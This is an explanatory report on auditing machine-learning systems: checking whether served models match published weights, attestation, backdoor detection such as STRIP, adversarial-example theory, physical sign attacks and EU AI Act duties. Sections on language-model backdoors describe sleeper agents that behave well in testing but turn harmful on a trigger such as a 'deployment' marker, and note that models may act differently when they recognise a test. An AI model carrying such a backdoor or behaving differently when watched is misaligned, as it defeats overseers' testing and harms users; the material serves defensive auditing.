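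Gao, Liang and Guestrin tried the test on compressed and watermarked versions of five open-weight models. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, its median power (the share of trials in which it detected the change) was 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test also detected fine-tuning (further training) more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

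They then audited 31 commercial services running four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 deviated from the weights Meta published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the deviations were large, and one service's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

A deviation does not necessarily mean worse answers. On a set of programming problems, the statistic explained about 39% of the variation in how far accuracy differed between versions. A deviation can also come from formatting. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found one service that the string comparison flagged in every trial because its replies lacked the leading space. With the space restored, the test flagged it 21% of the time.

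The test can also miss small changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that it detected 8-bit compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time. For larger models, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the replies came from the compressed version.

### Ranking replies against a local copy

The rank test of Zhu and colleagues needs only one reply from the service for each prompt, but it also needs a local copy of the model:

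1. Send a prompt to the service once and to the local copy 100 times.
2. For each token in each reply, use the local copy to find where that token stood among the possible next tokens: 1 for the most likely, 2 for the second, and so on.
3. Average the logarithms of these positions to get a score for the reply. Positions of 1, 1 and 4 give (0 + 0 + 1.39) / 3 = 0.46.
4. Find where the service's reply falls among the 100 local ones. If 83 of them score lower, its rank is 0.83.
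5. Repeat for many prompts and test whether the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the same model, about 10% of the ranks should fall in each tenth of the range. If it runs a compressed model that chooses unlikely words more often, too many ranks will be close to 1.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to a substitute model from 0% to 100% and averaged each test's statistical power over that range. For models compressed to 4 bits, the rank test averaged 0.39 to 0.64 and the string comparison 0.21 to 0.63. Neither reliably detected compression to 8 bits, where the highest average was 0.16. Both were much better at detecting hidden instructions that made the model ignore its safety training, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90 for the rank test and 0.75 to 0.82 for the string comparison.

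If a check fails to detect that a served model has been compressed to 8 bits, the effect on accuracy may be small. Cai and colleagues found that an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a broad multiple-choice exam, against 78.2% for the original. But a hospital that ran its safety tests on the original would be using a compressed version it hadn't tested.

The test also works only on models whose weights are public, because it needs a local copy. Zhu and colleagues had not tried it against a company that knew exactly how the test worked.

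### Tests that use a single token

Two methods from 2026 reduce the cost by asking for only one token per query. The method of Chauvin and colleagues looks for border inputs, where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. Sampling at a very low temperature makes such a tie extremely sensitive to changes in the model. If g is the gap between the scores of the two leading tokens and T is the temperature, the model chooses the leading one with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)). Suppose a tiny modification changes the gap by 0.01:

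| Gap before and after | Chance of the first token at T = 1 | Chance of the first token at T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0.01 | 50% → 50.25% | 50% → 73% |
| 1 → 0.99 | 73.1% → 72.9% | 100% → 100% |

At the low temperature, the change is clear with the tied input but does not show with the other. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small modification becomes easier to detect with a tied input and harder to detect with an untied one.

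A tester can find border inputs without access to the model's internals by sending many random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services tested. To check for a change later, the tester sends the border inputs again and compares the answers. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 services and put its cost at one-thirtieth that of the next cheapest test that uses only the text of replies.

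The method compares a service with its own past, so it works for closed models but can't show that the service was running the right model in the first place. Border inputs are, by design, more sensitive than ordinary ones. Hoque and colleagues tested only image classifiers, but their reasoning suggests that a company could learn to recognise border inputs too.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses everyday requests, such as asking for a random number between 1 and 100. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each tends to favour particular answers. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. Bruckner gave 165 models ten such tasks in four languages, for less than $35 in total, and compared the models by how much their answers differed.

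With all 40 combinations of task and language, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning the test rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 queries, the rate was 10.6%. These figures are probably optimistic for an audit, because both halves of each genuine comparison came from the same collection of answers. When the reference answers came from a different company running the same model, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880.

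Among 34 pairs of companies serving the same model, Bruckner found 10 whose answers were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. This 5th-percentile threshold doesn't support the paper's claim that the 10 pairs were further apart than two different models typically are. Bruckner notes innocent explanations for the differences, such as updated weights or compression that the model's developer allows. The census left out models whose reasoning can't be switched off, so the error rates don't apply to them.

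### Hardware attestation

If the company cooperates, hardware attestation can give the customer stronger evidence than any comparison of answers. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that protects the code and data inside it from alteration, even by the company that owns the machine. The processor signs measurements of the software and the model's weights, and the customer checks that they match the approved ones.

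Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without this protection. With 64 requests at once, the protection reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, about 3%. With a single request, it reduced output by 15%. The slowdown is small for a busy service, but the company needs suitable chips and must be willing to offer attestation. Customers also need a trustworthy record of the correct measurements, and they have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the company.

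Attestation avoids a weakness of comparing replies directly, where a mismatch isn't proof of substitution. When Cai and colleagues made two models always choose the most likely token, the replies from commercial services didn't exactly match those from a local copy on any of 100 prompts. Differences in hardware and software may be enough to cause this.

Attestation establishes only that the approved model is running. If that model contains a backdoor, the attested copy contains it too.

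### STRIP: when answers are too stable

A backdoored image classifier typically gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger is present, whatever else is in the picture. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to detect triggers. It blends the incoming image with many others and checks how the predictions change. Blending should make an ordinary image hard to classify, but an image with a strong trigger keeps getting the attacker's answer. Stable answers, which are a good sign in a consistency test, are a warning here because the overlays are strong enough that they should change the answer.

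The score is the average entropy of the predictions. If yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for the n-th of N blended images, then

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ.

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of one class and rises as it spreads its probability over more of them.

Gao, Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 8 and a backdoor whose trigger is a small white square in the corner. The square makes the model answer 7. Suppose the tester blends the 8 with four other digits, with and without the square, and the model splits its probability between its answer and one other digit. With invented probabilities, the results might be:

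| Blended with | Clean 8: answer and probability | Entropy | 8 with the square: answer and probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 (0.90) | 0.469 | 7 (0.999) | 0.011 |
| 3 | 3 (0.99) | 0.081 | 7 (0.999) | 0.011 |
| 0 | 8 (0.98) | 0.141 | 7 (0.999) | 0.011 |
| 7 | 9 (0.97) | 0.194 | 7 (0.999) | 0.011 |
| Average | | 0.221 | | 0.011 |

The clean image scores about 20 times as high as the one with the trigger. The formula measures how unsure the model is about each blended image, not whether its answers differ between images. If the model gave four different answers with complete certainty, the score would be 0 and the clean image would appear to contain the trigger. A tester should therefore also check how much the answers vary.

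Setting the threshold requires only clean images. In the digit experiment, the clean images' scores averaged 0.196 with a standard deviation of 0.074. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 1% of clean images fall below 0.196 − 2.33 × 0.074, or about 0.024. Gao, Xu and colleagues used 0.026, with 100 overlays per image. At that threshold, the method missed 1.85% of digits with the square and none of the triggered images in two sets of colour photographs.

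A hospital that checked 10,000 scans a month at this threshold would get about 100 false alarms a month even if no scan contained a trigger. Staff could look for a pattern among the flagged scans, since those with the same trigger should get the same answer from the classifier and perhaps share a visible mark. Such a mark is not necessarily malicious, because a classifier that had learned to rely on a hospital's own label in the corner of the scan might react the same way.

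STRIP relies on the trigger working on almost any image and surviving the blending. It may miss a backdoor that depends on what else the image shows, or one that an attacker has trained to evade this test. It also needs an input that contains the trigger. If none of the hospital's test scans contains it, a clean result before deployment is no evidence that the model has no backdoor, so STRIP is more useful for monitoring live scans.

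A follow-up, *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019), extended the idea to sound and to text, where it replaces some words at random. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 3% of clean inputs, the method missed an average of 1.1% of triggered texts and 3.55% of triggered recordings. The text and sound classifiers tested were small, with at most ten classes. A chatbot that writes free text has no short list of classes over which to calculate the entropy.

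### Backdoors in language models

A language model's trigger can be an ordinary fact about its situation. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes sleeper agents, which are models that behave well in testing but switch to harmful behaviour in a certain context, such as instructions that mention a particular year. Standard safety tests find the harmful behaviour only if they happen to recreate that context.

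*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) monitors a model's replies by comparing the meaning of each one with a baseline of safe behaviour, and mixes in questions with known answers. It reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms on a publicly available backdoored model. Like STRIP, this method catches the backdoor only when the trigger appears.

Other methods search for the trigger before deployment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports on a Microsoft scanner that does so without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. It identified 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most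 but not all of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, whose output varies more.

Suppose 1 in 100 of the models a hospital might buy has a backdoor like those 41. A model that passes the scan then has about a 0.12% chance of having one, down from 1%. This reduction applies only to backdoors like the ones in the test. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, well below the size of the leading models.

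A search can also come close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a version of Llama 2 7B that repeats a hateful sentence whenever the prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None set off the behaviour, but they would give a tester a good idea of what to try next.

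Researchers can also look for signs of a backdoor in the model's internal activity. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes, trained without examples of the trigger, that detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99. It warns that these results may not carry over to other model families or to backdoors trained to evade a known probe.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Patterns of internal activity distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But some of the patterns that revealed the trigger did not control the language switch, so suppressing them would not necessarily have removed the backdoor. A tester who disables a suspicious pattern therefore needs to check that the behaviour has stopped.

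In all these studies, the researchers knew which models had backdoors, so they could count the misses. A customer who gets a clean result cannot tell whether the test missed a backdoor. Methods that read internal activity also need access to the model itself, so a customer who can only send prompts has to rely on the developer to run them.

### Has the model changed, or the data?

Suppose the classifier reported pneumonia in 8% of scans when the hospital approved it and now reports it in 12%. An alarm that compares new scans with old ones may show that the scans have changed, but the model may have changed too. To check whether the model has changed, the hospital can keep a fixed reference set of, say, 500 scans from the approval period with the approved model's answers, and run the same scans through the served model.

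If all 500 answers match, the model has probably not changed in any way that affects many ordinary scans. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.6% of such scans would now get a different answer. The rise is then more likely to come from the patients, the scanners or how staff use them. The model could still have a backdoor, because the reference scans are unlikely to contain the trigger.

If some answers on the reference set differ, the model or the software around it has changed, but the data may have changed too. Suppose the approved model reported pneumonia in 8% of the reference scans, and the served model reports it in 9% of them and in 12% of the new scans. About 1 point of the 4-point rise then comes from the model, and the other 3 come from the difference between the two sets of scans. The 3 points have a margin of error because both sets are samples. Even one changed answer on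 the reference set needs an explanation, because an ordinary classifier should give the same answer to the same file. With a language model, staff should first measure how much its answers vary when nothing has changed.

The reference set should consist of the scanners' original files, so that it goes through the same resizing and conversion as new scans. Otherwise a fault in those steps would look like a change in the patients. Rerunning stored files doesn't test the scanner itself, so staff can also scan the same test object every month and compare the images.

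## Whether the weaknesses found matter in use

Even the approved classifier, free of backdoors, can misread a scan after a change too small to see. If a search finds such failures in 40% of scans, the hospital needs to know whether they could harm a patient. That depends partly on why the failures exist, which researchers disagree about.

### The nearest of many errors

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reports that random noise has to be very strong to fool most networks, yet for virtually any image there is a tiny perturbation that will fool them.

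Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that these tiny perturbations lead to ordinary errors that happen to lie close by. They start with a model whose decision boundary is flat, so that a plane separates the images it gets right from those it gets wrong. Suppose that adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every brightness value causes an error with probability μ. The ℓ2 distance from the original image to the nearest error is then

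d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

which is also the formula for the radius in randomised smoothing. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, d is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23.

Typical noise is much longer than the distance to the nearest error, which is about 0.23. Its length is about σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each brightness value and n is the number of values. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values and σ = 0.1, the length is about 39, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part has a standard deviation of 0.1 and exceeds 0.23 in 1% of cases.

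The distance grows very slowly as the model improves:

| Error rate in noise (σ = 0.1) | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |

Even a model that failed on only one noisy image in a million would also fail on an image about 80 times closer to the original than a typical noisy image is. A nearby adversarial example is therefore poor evidence that a model often fails on noisy images.

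On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, Ford and colleagues mostly found the nearest error at about the distance the formula predicts, even though real networks don't have flat boundaries. The fit can be poor for a single image. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246 and one search found an error at 0.189, but a search that accepted any wrong label found one at 0.024.

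If this account is right, a tester can learn a good deal from random noise, which takes much less computation than a worst-case search. Noise also helps to expose gradient masking. The failed defences that Ford and colleagues examined had only hidden the gradient, and they did not reduce errors in noise either. However, this check can mislead, as one adversarially trained digit classifier resisted small attacks without improving in noise.

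### Patterns that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue instead that a classifier learns any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice, and that an attacker can reverse a faint pattern with a faint change.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a number f(x) calculated from the image. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. Suppose a visible shadow has an average of 0.8 and an attacker can lower it by 0.1. The average is still positive at 0.7, so the shadow is robustly useful. If a faint texture has an average of 0.6 and the attacker can lower it by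 1, the average falls to −0.4, and the texture now points to the wrong class.

To test whether such faint features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. Take each CIFAR-10 training image and choose a wrong class for it.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network give that wrong class.
3. Label the altered image with the wrong class.
4. Train a new network on these images, then test it on normal, unaltered ones.

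With the wrong class chosen at random, the new network correctly classified 63.3% of normal images, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a second version, every image of a given class got the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled as cats. A network that learned the visible features would then label normal dogs as cats and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something useful from the perturbations.

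The second version is stronger evidence because in the first, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, visible features can leak into the new labels and account for a small part of the accuracy. "People do not see" may also be too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which, for most adversarial images, people guessed the computer's label more often than chance.

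On this account, the model uses real information that stays useful while new images come from the same source. If the model fails under attack, the hospital has reason to check whether the faint patterns survive a change of scanner or file format.

Both accounts can be true, since Ford and colleagues describe where the errors lie and Ilyas and colleagues explain why the boundary is so close. Neither account covers every case, and Ilyas and colleagues mention adversarial examples, built by another researcher, that don't use predictive features.

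Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say that adversarial examples still have no widely accepted explanation, and propose a third. They suggest that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attacker can disturb one by slightly activating many others. In small artificial networks, increasing the overlap made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. For a real image classifier, they could show only that adversarial training reduced the overlap, using an indirect measure.

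### Four questions about a failure

The hospital can't use any of these explanations to work out from an attack score how many errors the model will make in use. It still has to find out whether the altered input can occur, how often it will, how much harm the error would do, and whether a repair helps on unaltered data.

Some altered inputs can't arise in ordinary image files. A perturbation of length 0.23, spread evenly over a colour photograph, changes each value by about 0.15 of a brightness step, which an ordinary 8-bit file can't store. Other small changes, such as JPEG compression, happen every day. Ford and colleagues tested one network on photographs with severe noise and found 57% accuracy when they added the noise themselves, but 10% on the published copies of the same test, which had been saved as JPEG files. People could hardly see the difference, and nobody had chosen the compression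 to cause errors.

The second and third questions give an expected harm:

extra harm per month = scans per month × share affected × rise in error rate × cost per error.

Suppose the hospital reads 10,000 scans a month. Another clinic's transfer system heavily compresses 3% of them, which raises the error rate on those scans from 5% to 25%. A worst-case search also finds noise that causes errors in 40% of scans, and by a generous guess a scanner produces such noise by chance once in a million scans. With an average cost of $200 per error:

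| | Heavy compression | Worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|
| Scans affected per month | 300 | 0.01 |
| Rise in error rate | 20 points | 40 points |
| Extra errors per month | 60 | 0.004 |
| Extra cost per month | $12,000 | $0.80 |

The noise looks twice as harmful in a test report, but by accident it would cause one extra error in about 20 years.

An average cost can also mislead. If 10 of the 60 compression errors are missed pneumonias at $1,000 each and the other 50 are false alarms at $40 each, the total is still $12,000. A repair that removed only the false alarms would save $2,000.

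Repairing a weakness can introduce new errors. Suppose retraining on compressed scans prevents 45 of the 60 errors but raises the error rate on the other 9,700 scans by 0.3 percentage points. That adds 29 errors, for a net reduction of 16. If the rate rises by 0.5 points, the repair causes slightly more errors than it prevents. A repair for one condition can also reduce accuracy in another. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

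### When somebody chooses the input

The one-in-a-million figure is how often scanners produce the noise by chance, so it measures the risk of accidents but not of attacks. A dishonest clinic that sends scans to an insurer to support false claims can add the noise whenever it likes. If 40% of its altered scans fool the insurer's classifier and each false claim pays $5,000, then 20 altered scans a month bring in $40,000. Even a method that works only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

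Real attackers may have little use for tiny perturbations. Most research on defences assumes that the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable, and found no convincing example. Somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it. A malware writer can rewrite the program completely, as long as it still does its damage.

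They illustrated the point with the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence against small changes to every pixel. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit readable, accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, which required no knowledge of the model, they drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically found an error within six attempts.

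An attacker may not need to alter any inputs. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. This takes 20 attempts on average if the model's error rate on such inputs is 5%, but only 12 or 13 if a defence against tiny perturbations raises that rate to 8%.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, takes a partly different view in the same paper. He argues that the share of all possible inputs that cause errors seldom matters for security, because an attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, can be repeated and work against several models. The one-step method behind the "panda" and "gibbon" example produces a tiny share of all possible images, but it nearly always causes an error in most undefended models.

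Goodfellow also thinks it unrealistic to assume either that attackers are never present or that they always are. Designers should estimate how often an attack will occur and choose the model accordingly. If A₀ and R₀ are the undefended model's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy under attack, and A₁ and R₁ are the defended model's, the defence prevents more errors than it causes when the share of attacked inputs is above

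(A₀ − A₁) / [(A₀ − A₁) + (R₁ − R₀)].

The share of inputs that must be attacks for a defence to be worthwhile was 7.1% for one defence that Goodfellow discusses. For the two ResNet-50 networks that Taori and colleagues tested under weak attacks, it is (76.1 − 47.9) / (28.2 + 25.8), or 52%. Both figures depend on the attack used in the test. If a stronger attack narrowed the gap between the two models' accuracy under attack, the threshold would rise. The formula also counts all errors equally, so the threshold falls if errors under attack do more harm than ordinary ones.

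Evidence on how attackers behave mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies systems that detect network intruders, cites a finding by Apruzzese and colleagues that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that real attackers might instead try random changes and keep whichever works best. The attackers in NIST's real-world phishing example also relied on simple edits. A tester worried about attackers should therefore include crude, visible alterations as well as tiny ones.

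### Traffic signs, language models and scans

The most direct test of products on sale comes from driving. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They used three published attacks and two publicly available recognition models to design stickers meant to hide a sign from recognition systems. They put the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs and drove past each stickered sign three times.

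Of the 30 combinations of attack, model, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two hid the stop sign from the same car on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for the same attacks on unfamiliar research models in the original papers.

Part of the gap may come from the rest of the car's system. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second and still acted on it after it had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If it has a 90% chance of working at each of 20 independent moments, it succeeds on only 12% of drives. A fake sign has to fool the car only once, so even a 10% chance at each moment gives it an 88% chance overall. Testing the recognition model alone would therefore exaggerate the danger from stickers that hide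 signs and understate the danger from fake signs.

Memory can't explain which attacks failed, though, because the car that the stickers fooled had this memory and the one car without it resisted every attack. Three runs are also few, since a sticker that fails in all three could still have a true success rate as high as about 63%. All the runs took place in sunshine at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park. The weakness is real in at least one product, but Wang and colleagues reproduced it only in trials, and there seems to be no public record of anyone using it to cause a crash.

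Reports of "real-world" attacks need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed many such reports and found that some described academic tests, including tests on production systems, with no malicious attacker.

The alterations do occur when people use language models, because people make typing errors. Romanou and colleagues measured the effect of these errors only on benchmarks, and nobody seems to have measured how much harm they do in real conversations.

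In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared natural slips with worst-case edits in six small research models. In all six, replacing words or parts of words with ones chosen using the gradient did more damage than random replacements in the same places. Natural slips could still be very disruptive. Mistyping 5% of characters changed about half of the text that GPT-2 then wrote, while replacing 5% of words with synonyms changed 13%. The two rates aren't equivalent, since mistyping 5% of characters damages about 23% of five-letter words. Changed text is also not necessarily wrong, and GPT-2 dates from 2019, so these figures don't predict how a current chatbot would behave. Evidence of attacks on current chatbots, such as the adaptive search against Claude Fable 5, also comes from trials.

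Evidence from medicine is the thinnest. There seems to be no public record of an adversarially altered scan fooling a classifier in a working hospital, and no recent study of medical products comparable to the car trials. There is better evidence of failures without an attacker, such as the drop in performance that Zech and colleagues measured at another hospital system, although nobody was using their networks to treat patients. A hospital with a limited budget should therefore test for changes of site, scanner and file format first, and add worst-case searches if somebody could gain by altering the scans.

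### What the law and official guidance ask

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, treats accidents and attacks separately. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which must perform consistently throughout their life and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses, with measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data "where appropriate". The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

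Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no perturbation budget, flip rate or minimum accuracy. It leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with those of machine-learning research.

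These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. A classifier sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

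The US NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, as *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* points out. Under the 2023 version, organisations should evaluate a system's security and resilience, and document how far its results can be expected to hold outside the conditions in which it was developed. The framework doesn't prescribe a particular robustness test or a pass mark.

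## Systematic errors that perturbation tests miss

A hospital could fix every weakness its perturbation tests find and still have a classifier that misreads a whole class of scans. If the classifier makes the same error on a scan and on its altered copy, its answers match and the pair passes a consistency test.

Labels help only partly, because the altered scans and their labels still come from the original test set. A tester who has labels can also measure accuracy on the altered scans, but if an error doesn't show in the original test set, altering the scans may not reveal it.

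### A classifier that reads the scanner's mark

Suppose the first hospital scans its sickest patients with a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner of the image. In a test set of 1,000 scans, the mark appears on 460 of the 500 scans with pneumonia and 40 of the 500 without it. If the classifier has learned to predict pneumonia when, and only when, the mark is present, it is right on 460 + 460 = 920 scans.

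The tester slightly blurs and brightens every scan. The mark stays legible on all but 10 of the marked scans, so only 10 answers change. The second hospital's machines print no mark, so the classifier answers "no pneumonia" for every scan from that hospital. If 400 of 1,000 patients there have pneumonia, it misses all 400.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy at the first hospital | 92% |
| Flip rate after slight blurring and brightening | 1% |
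| Flip rate after painting out the mark | 50% |
| Accuracy at the second hospital | 60% |

A worst-case search with a small perturbation budget might not help either, because a bold printed mark is harder to disturb than the faint shadows of early pneumonia. Adversarial training can even make a model rely more on features like the mark.

Other errors can survive a perturbation test for different reasons, and each needs its own check:

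| Hidden error | Why the test misses it | Check that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable wrong answer | Every version of the question gets the same wrong answer | Independent ground truth |
| Shortcut | The alterations leave the cue in place | Removing the suspected cue |
| Excessive invariance | The test has no edits that should change the answer | Minimal edits that should change it |
| Poor results in a small subgroup | The subgroup barely affects the average | Results for each subgroup |
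| Equally accurate models that diverge | The test leaves out the conditions where they differ | Labelled samples from the target setting, run on the exact model |
| Wrong labels or a wrong objective | The model and the answer key contain the same error | Independent ground truth |
| Error shared by several models | Agreement between models looks like confirmation | Independent ground truth |
| Concept shift | The altered inputs keep their old labels | Samples labelled by the target setting's standards |

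A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case the results may not describe its behaviour in ordinary use.

### Wrong answers that stay the same

*From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) illustrates a stable error with a question about Morocco's capital. The model answers "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German. These answers are consistent but wrong, since the capital is Rabat.

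The rewording study by Faghih and colleagues suggests how common stable failures can be. GPT-4.1 answered 25.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly in every wording, 49.2% in at least one, and the other 50.8% in none. It declined about 11% of questions in their original wording, so on roughly 40% it gave a wrong answer to the original and no right answer to any rewording. A test for changes in correctness would count all of these as stable.

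Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats when it answers the same question many times. They collected the model's most likely answer and 15 randomly sampled answers, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

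A detector that measures how much the sampled answers vary had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This drop follows partly from the study's design, because Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for their lack of variation. A probe of the model's internal activity doesn't compare answers, so its lower performance on self-consistent errors is more informative. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUC of a probe trained on a different dataset fell from 0.91 to 0.73.

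*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports a similar pattern in arithmetic. Larger Qwen2.5 models were more accurate, but more of their remaining errors followed a recognisable structure. If the tester repeats the question, an error caused by a faulty rule will probably recur, unlike a random slip. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) also reports that more self-consistent models tend to be more vulnerable to known mistakes.

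Consistency is still useful evidence of correctness in many cases. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, placed a harmless sentence before each question, such as a remark about tourists visiting a castle before a problem about visitor numbers. They sampled 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured how far the two sets differed. Averaged over 16 models, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.917 on simple arithmetic problems and 0.823 on SimpleQA. On school statistics questions, the AUC was only 0.597, little better than guessing.

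Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions on which the models scored badly but changed their answers little. They suggest that the models share misconceptions about these topics, but the averages in the study don't establish this, because each model could be repeating a different wrong answer.

To find stable errors, a tester needs correct answers from a source other than the model, and should check a random sample of the model's stable answers as well as the unstable ones. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) still lists consistently repeated errors among the errors that sampling methods can miss.

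### Shortcuts, and what a well-chosen edit can do

The scanner's mark is a shortcut, meaning a spurious feature that a model relies on. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a real case that Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink made the network more accurate on test images from the same source. But the network is supposed to help doctors judge whether a lesion is cancerous, so in use they would not have marked it yet.

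Defenders of perturbation tests can reply that the tester chose the wrong alteration. Blurring leaves the ink in place, but a tester who suspects the ink can erase it and see whether the diagnosis changes. Erasing the ink is also a perturbation test, and it gives better evidence about the cause than a drop in accuracy at another clinic, where many things differ at once.

D'Amour and colleagues used such edits to look for gender stereotypes in versions of BERT, an early language model, that scored how similar two sentences were. They measured how much the score for "a doctor is walking" differed when it was paired with "a woman is walking" rather than "a man is walking". They repeated this for many professions and correlated the differences with the actual share of women in each one. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across 100 models that differed only in the random choices made during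 training. The models' ordinary test scores were all between 0.87 and 0.90, so those scores gave little sign of how much a model relied on gender.

An edit that removes a cue can also introduce a new one. If the tester covers the scanner's mark with a black box, the box itself may change the classifier's answer. As a control, the tester should put the same box on another empty part of the scan. If covering the mark changes 50% of answers and the control changes 1%, the mark is almost certainly responsible. Copying the mark onto unmarked scans gives a second check.

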